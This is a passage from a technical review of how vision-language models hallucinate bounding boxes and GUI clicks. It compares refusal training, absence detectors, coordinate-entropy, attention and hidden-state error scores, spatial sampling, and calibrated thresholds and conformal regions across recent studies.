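A higher overall score means a better model only for the mix of phrases in the test, although Yang and colleagues write that it means a strictly better one. If about 40% or more of the phrases had no target, GRPO and direct preference optimisation would both score higher than RC-GRPO. If fewer than about 7% had no target, the untrained model would score higher than RC-GRPO. A developer should estimate how often targets will be absent before choosing a method.

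The paper's tests also suggest that the forced refusal may not be very important. Removing it from the first stage lowered accuracy by only 1.0 point on present targets and 1.1 points on absent ones. Plain GRPO reached 80.0% on absent targets without forced refusals, so it must have received some training signal. The untrained model refused 5.3% of absent targets, and if those refusals were spread evenly, about 35% of groups of eight responses would contain at least one.

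The weight w made a much larger difference. Raising it led to fewer false boxes but more missed objects. At a weight of 0.2, present accuracy was 73.6%, the same as before training, but absent accuracy was only 19.6%. At half weight, present accuracy was 69.0% and absent accuracy 59.5%. At full weight, they were 60.9% and 74.5%.

#### Does the training carry over to other datasets?

The refusals carried over fairly well to gRefCOCO, which has three test splits, and to D3, a set of detailed object descriptions. The overall gRefCOCO score combines results for present and absent targets. D3 scores are average precision.

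| Measure | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: before / after | Qwen3-VL-4B: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| gRefCOCO, absent accuracy | 3–6% / 62–72% | 70–77% / 78–85% |
| gRefCOCO, overall | 38–47% / 55–65% | 62–72% / 65–76% |
| D3, all descriptions | 26.4 / 34.0 | 34.8 / 36.8 |
| D3, descriptions of something missing | 26.7 / 29.2 | 29.3 / 33.7 |

The last row covers phrases such as "refrigerator without fruit", where the refrigerator can be present. These phrases test both whether a model handles negation and whether it can refuse.

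The results for supervised fine-tuning show why a second dataset is necessary. Its accuracy on absent targets was 95.4% on FineCops-Ref but 12.8% on gRefCOCO, a large drop similar to the one Li and colleagues found. RC-GRPO avoided this drop, but its loss of accuracy on present targets was not small for every model. For MiniCPM-V 4.6, it raised accuracy on absent targets from 1.0% to 53.8% and lowered accuracy on present targets from 61.8% to 52.8%.

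### Detecting absence while leaving the model unchanged

Another approach keeps the original model as it is and adds a separate check. Nautiyal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, attach a small network to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP divides the image into 196 patches. For each patch, the added network estimates the evidence that it belongs to the object in the phrase, and the evidence that it does not. It stores these as two numbers, α and β, which both start at 1:

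mean = α / (α + β)

vacuity = 2 / (α + β)

The mean shows where the object probably is, and vacuity measures how little evidence there is either way.

| Patch | α | β | Mean | Vacuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence that it shows the object | 9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Strong evidence that it does not | 1 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| No evidence | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

Background patches around a real object show strong evidence against it. To distinguish an absent object from this case, Nautiyal and colleagues train the network to leave every patch near α = β = 1 when the phrase has no target. The absence score is the negative of the largest α + β in the image. It is −10 if the image contains a patch like those in the first two rows, and −2, its maximum, if every patch is like the one in the third row.

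On gRefCOCO, this score separated absent from present targets with an AUROC of 0.849 for people and 0.813 for other objects. A threshold chosen on separate images rejected about two thirds of the no-target phrases and kept 93% of the phrases with targets for people and 87% for other objects. A version that produced a single number per patch, without tracking evidence, reached AUROCs of 0.823 and 0.789, so the evidence map added only about 0.025.

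PROVE learns from labelled absences, although it has no separate classifier for presence. About 9% of its roughly 209,000 training examples have no target. Without the part of the training that uses these examples, the AUROC fell to 0.56 for people and 0.57 for other objects, barely better than chance. Leaving CLIP unchanged saves computing, but the method still requires collecting phrases without targets.

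#### Checking a phrase step by step

VIRO comes closer to working without such labels. A language model translates the phrase into a short program, and other models carry out the steps. For "the hat to the left of the bag", the program would find hats, find bags, and keep any hat that is left of a bag. If a step finds nothing, the program stops and reports that there is no target.

Each step that finds objects also checks for false detections. The program crops each proposed box and uses CLIP to compare how well the box's label, such as "hat", and each of a list of common categories match the crop. It keeps the box only if the label scores higher than the categories by a large enough average margin. CLIP tends to give some words higher scores than others, so Park and colleagues set a separate threshold for each label using 5,000 ordinary photographs.

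The table shows what each addition contributed on pictures of people. Present accuracy comes from RefCOCO and absent accuracy from gRefCOCO.

| Version | Present | Absent |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO alone | 57.1% | 22.8% |
| With the phrase split into steps | 74.6% | 38.9% |
| With spatial checks | 74.6% | 39.3% |
| With CLIP checks, one threshold | 74.4% | 43.1% |
| With CLIP checks, a threshold for each label | 71.9% | 50.2% |

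Splitting the phrase into steps helped most, even without the explicit checks. The complete system refused far more of the no-target phrases than earlier systems of this kind, which refused at most 7.5%. However, Qwen2.5-VL-72B with the extra line in its prompt refused nearly as many as the complete system (47.3%) and found far more of the targets that were present (91.7%). VIRO has an advantage when one phrase applies to many images, as in a robot's search, because it writes the program once and then needs about 0.7 seconds per image.

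#### Using the model's internal signals

*From Routing Signals to Selective Review* (Guo, Fayyaz and Peng, 2026) uses signals inside the VLM to predict whether an object is missing from the image. In some large models, each layer contains many small networks called experts, and a router assigns each token to a few of them. When Qwen3-VL-30B processes "What color is the dog?", its 48 layers produce 6,144 routing probabilities for the word "dog". Before the model writes an answer, a simple classifier uses these probabilities to predict whether the image contains a dog. If it predicts that the dog is absent, the system repeats the question with an instruction to check for a dog and to say so if there is none.

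The classifier had an AUROC of 0.9988 on images like those in its training data and 0.81 on an outside dataset. Selective review raised the share of correct answers from 66.8% to 89.0% on images like the training data and from 83.4% to 95.6% on the outside dataset. But when the classifier wrongly flagged an object that was present, the second prompt turned 7.9% of the right answers into wrong ones.

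The routing probabilities may not be special, since a classifier using the model's hidden states reached 0.9979. The training was also extensive, with 20,000 labelled pairs of images. Editing software had removed the object from one image in each pair, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise traces of editing. The study tested text answers to false-premise questions, so it is still unknown whether the same signal would stop a false box.

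Simply asking the VLM whether the object is in the image may work as well. In *Where Does Proposal Selection Fail?*, Ma, Yan and Wu (2026) trained a small network on the internal features of frozen models to judge whether a target was present. The VLM's own yes-or-no answer was better than this network on every public no-target benchmark they tried. Developers should therefore try asking the VLM before they build a separate detector of absence.

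### When the description is only slightly wrong

A model that draws a box for a hat on an empty bench is plainly hallucinating. Many rejection items in *GroundingME* are less clear. One describes a light-haired child in a long-sleeved white shirt and black trousers, but the light-haired child in the image wears a short-sleeved white shirt and blue shorts. In one attempt, Qwen3-VL-235B identified both differences, reasoned that the description "might have an error", and drew a box around the child.

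That reading is reasonable because people describe things carelessly. Someone who asks for "the brown leather bag" when the only bag is canvas probably wants that bag. Similarly, the model's box surrounds a real child who fits most of the description.

But the prompt included an instruction to make sure that all details were accurate, so the box was an error in this test. Assuming that the user misdescribed an object can also be dangerous. If a nurse asks for the vial with a red cap and the only vial has a blue cap, a robot should not assume that the nurse misremembered the colour. How much a detail matters depends on the task, and the model often cannot infer this from the phrase.

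Under the definition used here, the box is a hallucination if the model returns it without comment, because it presents the child as matching a description that the image contradicts. The box would not be a hallucination if the model added that the child has short sleeves and blue shorts. The model had already identified these details, but the required output allowed only a box or a null value. Adding a field for mismatches would let the user decide whether the child is the right one.

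## Boxes on the wrong object and clicks on the wrong target

Even when an object is in the image, a VLM can put its box in the wrong place. The box may be too loose around the right object, cut part of it off, or surround a different object. Most tests count these as the same error, although the consequences differ. Computer-use agents are VLMs that operate software by clicking on a screenshot. The distinction also matters for them, because a click near the edge of the right button works but a click on the button beside it may delete a file.

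### Loose boxes and boxes on another object

Suppose a leather bag stands beside the canvas bag on the bench. Someone asks a VLM to locate the canvas bag, which an annotator has marked at [400, 200, 800, 600]. The table sorts four possible answers by Cui and colleagues' rule. An incorrect box is a wrong-object error if its IoU with the annotated box is below 0.1, a partial overlap from 0.1 to 0.3, and a wrong extent from 0.3 to 0.5.

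| Written box | What it surrounds | IoU | Type | Centre inside the annotated box? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [400, 300, 800, 700] | Most of the canvas bag | 0.60 | Right | Yes |
| [200, 100, 900, 800] | The canvas bag and much of the bench | 0.33 | Wrong extent | Yes |
| [500, 650, 750, 900] | The leather bag | 0 | Wrong object | No |
| [450, 350, 550, 450] | The clasp of the canvas bag | 0.06 | Wrong object | Yes |

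A robot that reaches for the centre of the box would touch the canvas bag in every case except the third. A program that crops the box and passes the crop to another model could also use a loose box. For these uses, the box on the leather bag is the error to catch. Someone who wants to measure the bag or erase it from the photograph needs accurate edges, so the loose box fails too. Some errors fall between a loose box and a box on the wrong object. *Hi-Token* (2026) reports that when existing models are asked for one zebra in a group, they find the right area but include neighbouring animals or miss part of the target.

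As the clasp example shows, a low IoU is only a rough sign that a model chose the wrong object. In the main test by Cui and colleagues, 72.6% of wrong-object errors covered another annotated object. The rest could be parts of objects, background or unlabelled objects. Some answers counted as errors may also be correct. Among items whose annotations another project had re-checked, about a third of the wrong-object errors occurred on items with faulty annotations.

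### Why coordinate probabilities are a weak guide

Suppose a model writes each coordinate as a single token, and for the left edge of a box it gives 298, 299, 300, 301 and 302 a probability of 0.2 each. These values differ by at most four units, so they all describe practically the same box. In another photograph, the model gives 0.6 to 200, the left edge of the canvas bag, and 0.4 to 650, the left edge of the leather one. The second prediction looks safer by both token probability (0.6 against 0.2) and entropy (0.67 against 1.61), yet it is the only one that could put the box on the wrong bag. The measures mislead here because probability is split between neighbouring numbers, just as it is between two names for the same object.

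Writing the digits separately creates a related problem, because averaging their probabilities can make harmless uncertainty about a box's exact position look far worse than serious uncertainty about which object to box. For example, a box may be written as twelve digits, with one leading digit deciding between the two bags. If the model writes that digit with a probability of 0.6 and the other eleven with near certainty, because the first choice has settled which bag the box will surround, the geometric mean of the probabilities is 0.96. If the model is instead nearly certain which bag to box but spreads each of the four units digits evenly over five values, the mean is 0.58.

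Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?*, therefore weight each digit's entropy by its place value, a method called PACE (Place-Aware Coordinate Entropy). With weights of 100, 10 and 1, the doubtful leading digit contributes more than the four units digits together, as it should (67 against 6.4). In tests on two screenshot collections, ScreenSpot-Pro and ScreenSpot-v2, PACE was better than its rivals at scoring wrong clicks as more uncertain than right ones in all the main comparisons. It needs no model run beyond the one that produces the click. But weighting by place value can overstate uncertainty. The numbers 299 and 300 differ in every digit, so a model that hesitates between them looks as uncertain as one that hesitates between 200 and 300.

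On Cui and colleagues' main test of 1,200 items, the average log probability of the coordinates had an AUROC of only 0.612 to 0.665 as an error score across six models. They also measured how informative each digit was. For three Qwen models, the probability that the hundreds digit would change had an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.75, while the units digit was close to chance, at 0.50 to 0.54. The plain average over all digits reached 0.68 to 0.72 on the same items, about 0.03 less than the hundreds digit alone. Averaging therefore explains part of the low AUROC, but even the most informative digit is a mediocre predictor of errors.

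The mismatch between tokens and distances also affects training. If an edge is ten units too far out, a box that should be 400 units wide still has an IoU of 0.98, but one that should be 20 units wide falls to 0.67. Ordinary fine-tuning scores only the token, so it doesn't account for this difference. *Hi-Token* splits each coordinate into three tokens from a vocabulary of 60, instead of using one of 1,000 tokens. With the same model and training data, this raised the share of boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5 by 14.9 points on RefCOCO. A second training stage rewards accurate coordinates but withholds that reward when the box barely overlaps the target, because a box on the wrong object could otherwise be rewarded for a few matching digits.

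### Does the model attend to the region it names?

In *Propose and Attend*, Shalam, Ben Baruch and colleagues (2026) score boxes by attention instead of token probability. They argue that log probabilities mix the quality of a box with the ambiguity of the input, and that coordinate tokens become almost certain once the model has committed to a prediction. Their score, Multi-Token Localized Attention (MTLA), sums the attention from a prediction's tokens to the part of the image inside the predicted box. A box around a bag that does not exist should receive little of this attention.

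The score needs no training, and the researchers also applied it to time spans in video and audio. It raised the AUROC for hallucinated regions by 7 to 38 points over the best earlier training-free method. Using it to rank the boxes of an open 8-billion-parameter model raised average precision on COCO from 20.4 to 37.0.

Cui and colleagues re-tested MTLA on two tasks and got very different results. They first asked Qwen3-VL-8B to list every object from COCO's 80 classes in 200 photographs. Of its 2,337 boxes, 61.5% were hallucinated, and MTLA reached an AUROC of 0.886, close to the published 0.890. But a box's position in the list alone reached 0.834, because later boxes were more often wrong. The same shortcut inflated attention scores for captions. Among boxes at similar positions, a variant of MTLA still reached 0.771, so it measured more than position.

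In the second task, locating the one object that a phrase describes, the AUROC fell to between 0.547 and 0.609. A model that wrongly draws its box around a leather bag may well attend to that bag, and high attention inside the box then counts as support for the wrong answer. MTLA works much better for detecting boxes that contain no object than boxes around the wrong object.

### Reading a box from the model before it writes one

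To find wrong-object errors, Cui and colleagues compare the written box with a second, cruder box that they extract from the same run of the model. They take the hidden state h at the last token of the prompt, just before the model writes any coordinates. A linear map turns this list of numbers into a box:

read-out = W × h + c

W and c are the values that best reproduce the model's own boxes on about 2,000 training phrases, with a penalty on large weights. The targets are the model's answers and not the correct ones, so nobody has to annotate the images. The error score, which they call the self-prediction residual, is the disagreement between the two boxes:

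residual = 1 − IoU(read-out, written box)

Suppose the read-out for "the canvas bag" is [400, 300, 800, 700]. If the model writes the correct box, [400, 200, 800, 600], its IoU with the read-out is 0.6 and the residual is 0.4. If the model writes the box around the leather bag, that box and the read-out share 12,500 of the 210,000 square units they cover together, so the IoU is 0.06 and the residual is 0.94.

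The read-out locates targets poorly, with 39% to 47% of items right across three models, compared with 85% to 88% for the written boxes. It can still help detect mistakes, because that only requires finding roughly the right part of the image. The method flags answers for review but does not correct them, because the read-out does not give the correct box.

Since the residual is weak on loose boxes, the researchers add it to a more general score. A second linear map, the probe, predicts from the hidden states how far the box would move if the model saw a slightly shifted image or sampled another answer. The extra answers are necessary only in training. After standardising both scores (subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation), the combined score is

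probe + 0.5 × residual

They used labelled answers from two models to choose the weight of 0.5 and kept it for the others. The table gives averages over six models from the Qwen, InternVL and LLaVA families on the 1,200 test items. The wrong-object AUROC is calculated from wrong-object errors and right answers only.

| Score | AUROC, all errors | AUROC, wrong-object errors | Wrong-object errors caught by reviewing a fifth of answers |
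|---|---|---|---|
| Average log probability of the coordinates | 0.633 | – | 30.9% |
| Residual alone | 0.695 | 0.808 | – |
| Probe alone | 0.789 | 0.788 | 50.5% |
| Probe and residual | 0.796 | 0.829 | 60.7% |

Random selection would catch 20% of errors. The residual raised the share of wrong-object errors caught from 50.5% to 60.7%, but the share of all errors caught rose only from 51.8% to 52.4%. Across the six models, the review caught 42 more wrong-object errors and 41 fewer errors of other kinds. The benefit varied by model. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the number of wrong-object errors caught rose from 39 to 52 out of 76, while for the 7-billion-parameter version it rose by one.

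Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how serious each error is. Cui and colleagues put the break-even point at a wrong-object error that is 0.86 times as serious as another error. For a robot that must pick up the right bag, the ratio is well above that. For someone tracing the outlines of objects, a wrong object may be no worse than a bad edge, and the residual then makes almost no difference.

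#### Does the residual reveal what this model got wrong?

Most of the evidence suggests that a large residual means the item is hard, rather than that the model has lost track of the object it was about to locate. When the researchers replaced a model's residual with the average residual of the other five models on the same item, the gain was about the same. But in 559 pairs where one model was right and another put its box on the wrong object for the same item, the residual identified the model that had erred 60.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

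When the model boxed the wrong object, the centre of the read-out lay on average about a quarter of the way from the written box to the annotated object, after correcting for the read-out's general tendency towards the average box. It shifted much less towards other objects of the same class. So in some of these cases, the hidden state before the model writes the box contains weak information about the right object.

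The method fails on small targets because the read-out's centre is typically off by 7% to 8% of the image side on RefCOCO, and by more on some other datasets, so it cannot separate two small objects close together. On everyday photographs from Objects365 and on aerial images, adding the residual lowered the AUROC by 0.032 for targets narrower than about twice the typical read-out error. The method also requires access to hidden states.

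### Boxes that stay put under seven altered views

An alternative is to ask the model again and measure how far the box moves. Cui and colleagues did this seven times per item, using shifted images, compressed images, added noise and resampled answers. They counted an error as stable if all seven new boxes overlapped the original box with an IoU of at least 0.5. These stable errors are a spatial form of self-consistent error. The table gives AUROCs for all errors on a separate set of about 1,150 items.

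| Model | Errors stable in all seven views | One shifted image | Seven views | Box of another model | Probe and residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 21% | 0.765 | 0.837 | 0.861 | 0.829 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 26% | 0.787 | 0.834 | 0.835 | 0.848 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 44% | 0.690 | 0.780 | 0.800 | 0.858 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 48% | 0.691 | 0.766 | 0.792 | 0.837 |

The newer Qwen3-VL models repeated nearly half of their errors, about twice the share of the Qwen2.5-VL models, and altered views were correspondingly worse at detecting their mistakes. Comparing a model's box with another model's takes one extra run, instead of seven for altered views, and worked at least as well for all four models. The probe and residual need no extra run at test time and had the highest AUROC for three of the four models. They still reached 0.75 to 0.87 when separating stable errors from equally stable correct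 answers. These figures may be somewhat too high because the researchers had examined this set for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Qwen3-VL-4B while designing the method.

### Variability in space

A click is a single point, and it is correct if it lands inside the target's box. Cui and colleagues adapted the residual to clicks by measuring the distance between the point the model wrote and one read from its hidden state. This raised the probe's AUROC by 0.070 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B but by only 0.015 to 0.020 for two other models.

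Wang, Fan and Wang (2026), in *SafeGround*, need no hidden states. They sample ten clicks for the same instruction at a temperature of 1 and measure how widely the clicks scatter. A program divides the screenshot into patches 14 pixels wide and computes the share of clicks in each, which gives a density map. It discards patches with no more than 30% of the fullest patch's share and joins the remaining patches into regions where they touch along an edge. A region's score S is the average share of its patches. With at least two regions, the program computes three measures of dispersion:

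ambiguity = 1 − (S(1) − S(2)) / S(1)

entropy = −Σ p(i) ln p(i) / ln M

concentration deficit = 1 − Σ p(i)²

S(1) and S(2) are the two highest scores, M is the number of regions, and p(i) is a region's score divided by the sum of all the scores. Ambiguity compares the top two scores, while the other two measures use all the regions. With only one region, the entropy and the deficit are zero, and ambiguity is 1 − S(1) or 0.1, whichever is larger. The final score weights the deficit by 0.6 and the other two measures by 0.2 each.

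| Ten sampled clicks | Ambiguity | Entropy | Concentration deficit | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in one patch | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Eight on one button, two on another | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Six on one button, four on another | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Ten separate patches along one search bar | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The score behaves as it should for one tight cluster (0.02) and for two clusters of six and four (0.62), but it is less reliable in the other rows. Two stray clicks out of ten hardly affect the score because the program discards their patch as too sparse, yet a third would raise it from 0.04 to 0.51. The search bar gets the worst score, although every click would work, because the program has no information about the elements on the screen. A grouping program makes the same kind of mistake when it splits answers with the same meaning.

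A cluster of clicks on the wrong button also scores 0.02. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method has less information to use when a model's samples hardly vary. For Holo1.5-3B, one of the six models they tested, the method's AUROC fell from 0.806 at a temperature of 1 to 0.682 at 0.3. Token probability reached 0.758 for the same model in the main comparison, so sampling at too low a temperature can make the method perform worse than token probability.

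At a temperature of 1, the spatial score beat token probability for all four models that provided both, by margins ranging from 0.018 for UI-TARS-1.5-7B to 0.054 for Holo1.5-7B. The test used ScreenSpot-Pro, a set of 1,581 crowded screenshots of professional software. The study assessed one of the ten sampled clicks, chosen at random, which may explain part of the score's success. If six clicks land on the right button and four on the wrong one, a random choice fails 40% of the time, whereas a click in the larger cluster would be right. A simple vote among the samples would therefore avoid some of the errors that the score flags.

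### From a score to a threshold

An agent also needs a threshold that determines which clicks to carry out. SafeGround sets it on calibration data with known correct targets. For each possible threshold, it counts the accepted clicks (n) and how many of them are wrong (X), then computes a cautious upper limit on the true error rate, the Clopper–Pearson bound. This is the highest error rate that would still give a 5% chance of X or fewer errors in n clicks. If none of 100 accepted clicks is wrong, the bound is 3.0%. If ten are wrong, it is about 16.4%, so a developer who allows 15% would have to choose a stricter threshold even though the observed rate is 10%.

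The program picks the highest threshold whose bound stays within the allowed risk. In 100 random splits of the data, the average error rate on the remaining clicks stayed below that risk. However, the proof covers only a single threshold fixed in advance, while the program tries every score in the calibration data and keeps the most permissive one that passes. With so many attempts, a threshold can pass by luck. Cui and colleagues avoid this by testing their thresholds in a fixed order, from strictest to loosest, and stopping at the first failure.

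The risk limits were also high. Wang and colleagues report results for limits from 34% to 50%, and for one model, GTA1-7B, no threshold met a limit below 46%. An agent that gets a third of its executed clicks wrong is unfit to approve payments, the paper's example of an action where errors are costly.

The threshold is more convincing as a way to divide work between two models. At the 34% limit, Holo1.5-7B made its low-scoring clicks itself and passed the rest to Gemini 3 Pro. The pair was right 58.7% of the time, compared with 52.4% for Holo1.5-7B alone and 53.3% for Gemini alone. When UI-TARS-1.5-7B replaced Holo1.5-7B, the pair reached 53.7%, only 0.4 percentage points better than Gemini alone.

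Any such guarantee assumes that the calibration data resemble the data in use. Cui and colleagues calibrated thresholds on RefCOCO to keep the error rate at or below 8%, then applied them to Objects365. The error rate exceeded 8% in 68% and 78% of the trials for the two Qwen2.5-VL models, but in only 2% for Qwen3-VL-4B, so a transfer that works for one model may not work for another.

### Does the best score for one model suit another?

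*Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) compares 27 error scores in a benchmark called ARGUS. It tests four open models on four collections of screenshots, for 16 combinations. It also tests GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which now have successors. These commercial models do not expose token probabilities, hidden states or attention, so only eight of the scores could be used with them.

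For each combination, the researchers ranked the scores by AUROC. They compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for the same order, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for opposite orders.

| Rankings compared | Number of pairs | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of open-model combinations | 120 | 0.705 |
| Same open model, different datasets | 24 | 0.79 |
| Same dataset, different open models | 24 | 0.69 |
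| Qwen2.5-VL-72B and a commercial model | 12 | 0.08 |
| Pairs of commercial combinations | 66 | 0.127 |

A developer who has found a good score for an open model can probably keep using it when the screenshots change, and with somewhat more risk when the model changes. The averages imply a correlation of about 0.68 for pairs that differ in both model and dataset, so changing the dataset along with the model lowers the correlation only slightly more. The ranking for an open model does not predict the ranking for a commercial one. The individual correlations ranged from −0.76 to 0.88.

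Part of that collapse could come from having fewer scores to rank. With only eight, a few small differences in AUROC can reorder much of the list, and the restricted set excludes the scores that did best on open models. Comparing open models on the same eight scores would show how much of the drop is due to the commercial models. Either way, the practical advice is to retest the candidate scores on labelled clicks from the target model.

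Scores based on hidden states came first in 13 of the 16 combinations with open models, with AUROCs of up to 0.889. The strongest of these scores learn from clicks already marked right or wrong, which gives them an advantage over token probability and sampling. In the 12 combinations with commercial models, stated confidence came first in six. A very simple measure, the share of five sampled clicks that land within 50 pixels of the original one, came first in the other six.

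A recommendation to use stated confidence can transfer badly from one model to another. On ScreenSpot-V2, asking once for a confidence figure gave an AUROC of 0.966 for Gemini, 0.556 for GPT-5.4 and 0.524 for Claude. The Gemini result needs caution because the model hit only 44.7% of the targets in this easy collection, while the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B hit 88.3%. A gap that large suggests that something about the set-up, such as the coordinate format, caused many of Gemini's misses, and such misses may be unusually easy to detect.

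Kumar and colleagues also checked whether the scores distinguished near misses from distant ones. They divided the distance between the click and the target's centre by the square root of the target's area. For a button 100 pixels wide and 25 high, that root is 50, so a click 30 pixels above the centre misses with a normalised distance of 0.6, and one 600 pixels away misses with a normalised distance of 12. The best score for detecting misses was also the best for ranking their severity in only 2 of the 16 open combinations. Similarly, for boxes, the residual detects wrong objects well but loose edges poorly.

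### Drawing a region around the click

An agent could report a region that probably contains the target, instead of a number. Conformal prediction sets the size of this region from past errors. Suppose that 90 of 100 calibration clicks landed within 300 pixels of the target's centre. A disk of radius 300 pixels around each new click should then contain the centre about 90% of the time, apart from a small correction for sample size. The errors can follow any distribution, but the new clicks must resemble the calibration clicks.

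A fixed radius is the same for easy and hard clicks. The normalised version divides each calibration distance by the click's error score, finds the value that 90% of these ratios stay below, and multiplies that value by each new click's score to get its radius. If the value is 500, a click with a score of 0.1 gets a radius of 50 pixels and one with a score of 0.9 gets 450.

In ARGUS, the fixed disks for open models had radii of 132 to 269 pixels on ScreenSpot-V2 and 833 to 1,547 pixels on ScreenSpot-Pro, for a target coverage of 90%. Normalising with a good error score reduced the radius for UI-TARS on ScreenSpot-Pro from 1,469 to 1,076 pixels. A disk of that size would still fill 44% of a 3,840 by 2,160 pixel screen, so it would be useless for deciding where to click even if it met its coverage target exactly.

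Coverage also fell short in some cases. For Gemini on ScreenSpot-Pro, fixed disks designed for 95%, 90% and 80% coverage achieved 92.6%, 88.4% and 79.5%. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to differences between the calibration and test clicks. The shortfall is small, but both sets of clicks came from the same collection of screenshots, and a new program or screen size could increase it. The coverage guarantee is also an average over all clicks. If four fifths of the clicks are in simple menus and the rest are in crowded toolbars, disks that contain every menu target but only half of the toolbar targets still reach 90% overall.

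A disk around the click can contain the target's centre even when the click misses the target. For example, a click 12 pixels from the centre of a 16-pixel-wide icon misses the icon, but a 300-pixel disk around the click contains the icon's centre. The same disk can also exclude the centre when the click is right, as when a click lands on a 1,200-pixel-wide search bar 500 pixels from its centre.

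A single disk is also the wrong shape when the model is choosing between two buttons. If it clicks on one and the target is the other, 600 pixels away, a disk centered on the click needs a radius of at least 600 pixels to reach the target, and it will include everything between them. Two small regions, like those SafeGround finds when its sampled clicks form two clusters, would give a person a clearer choice.
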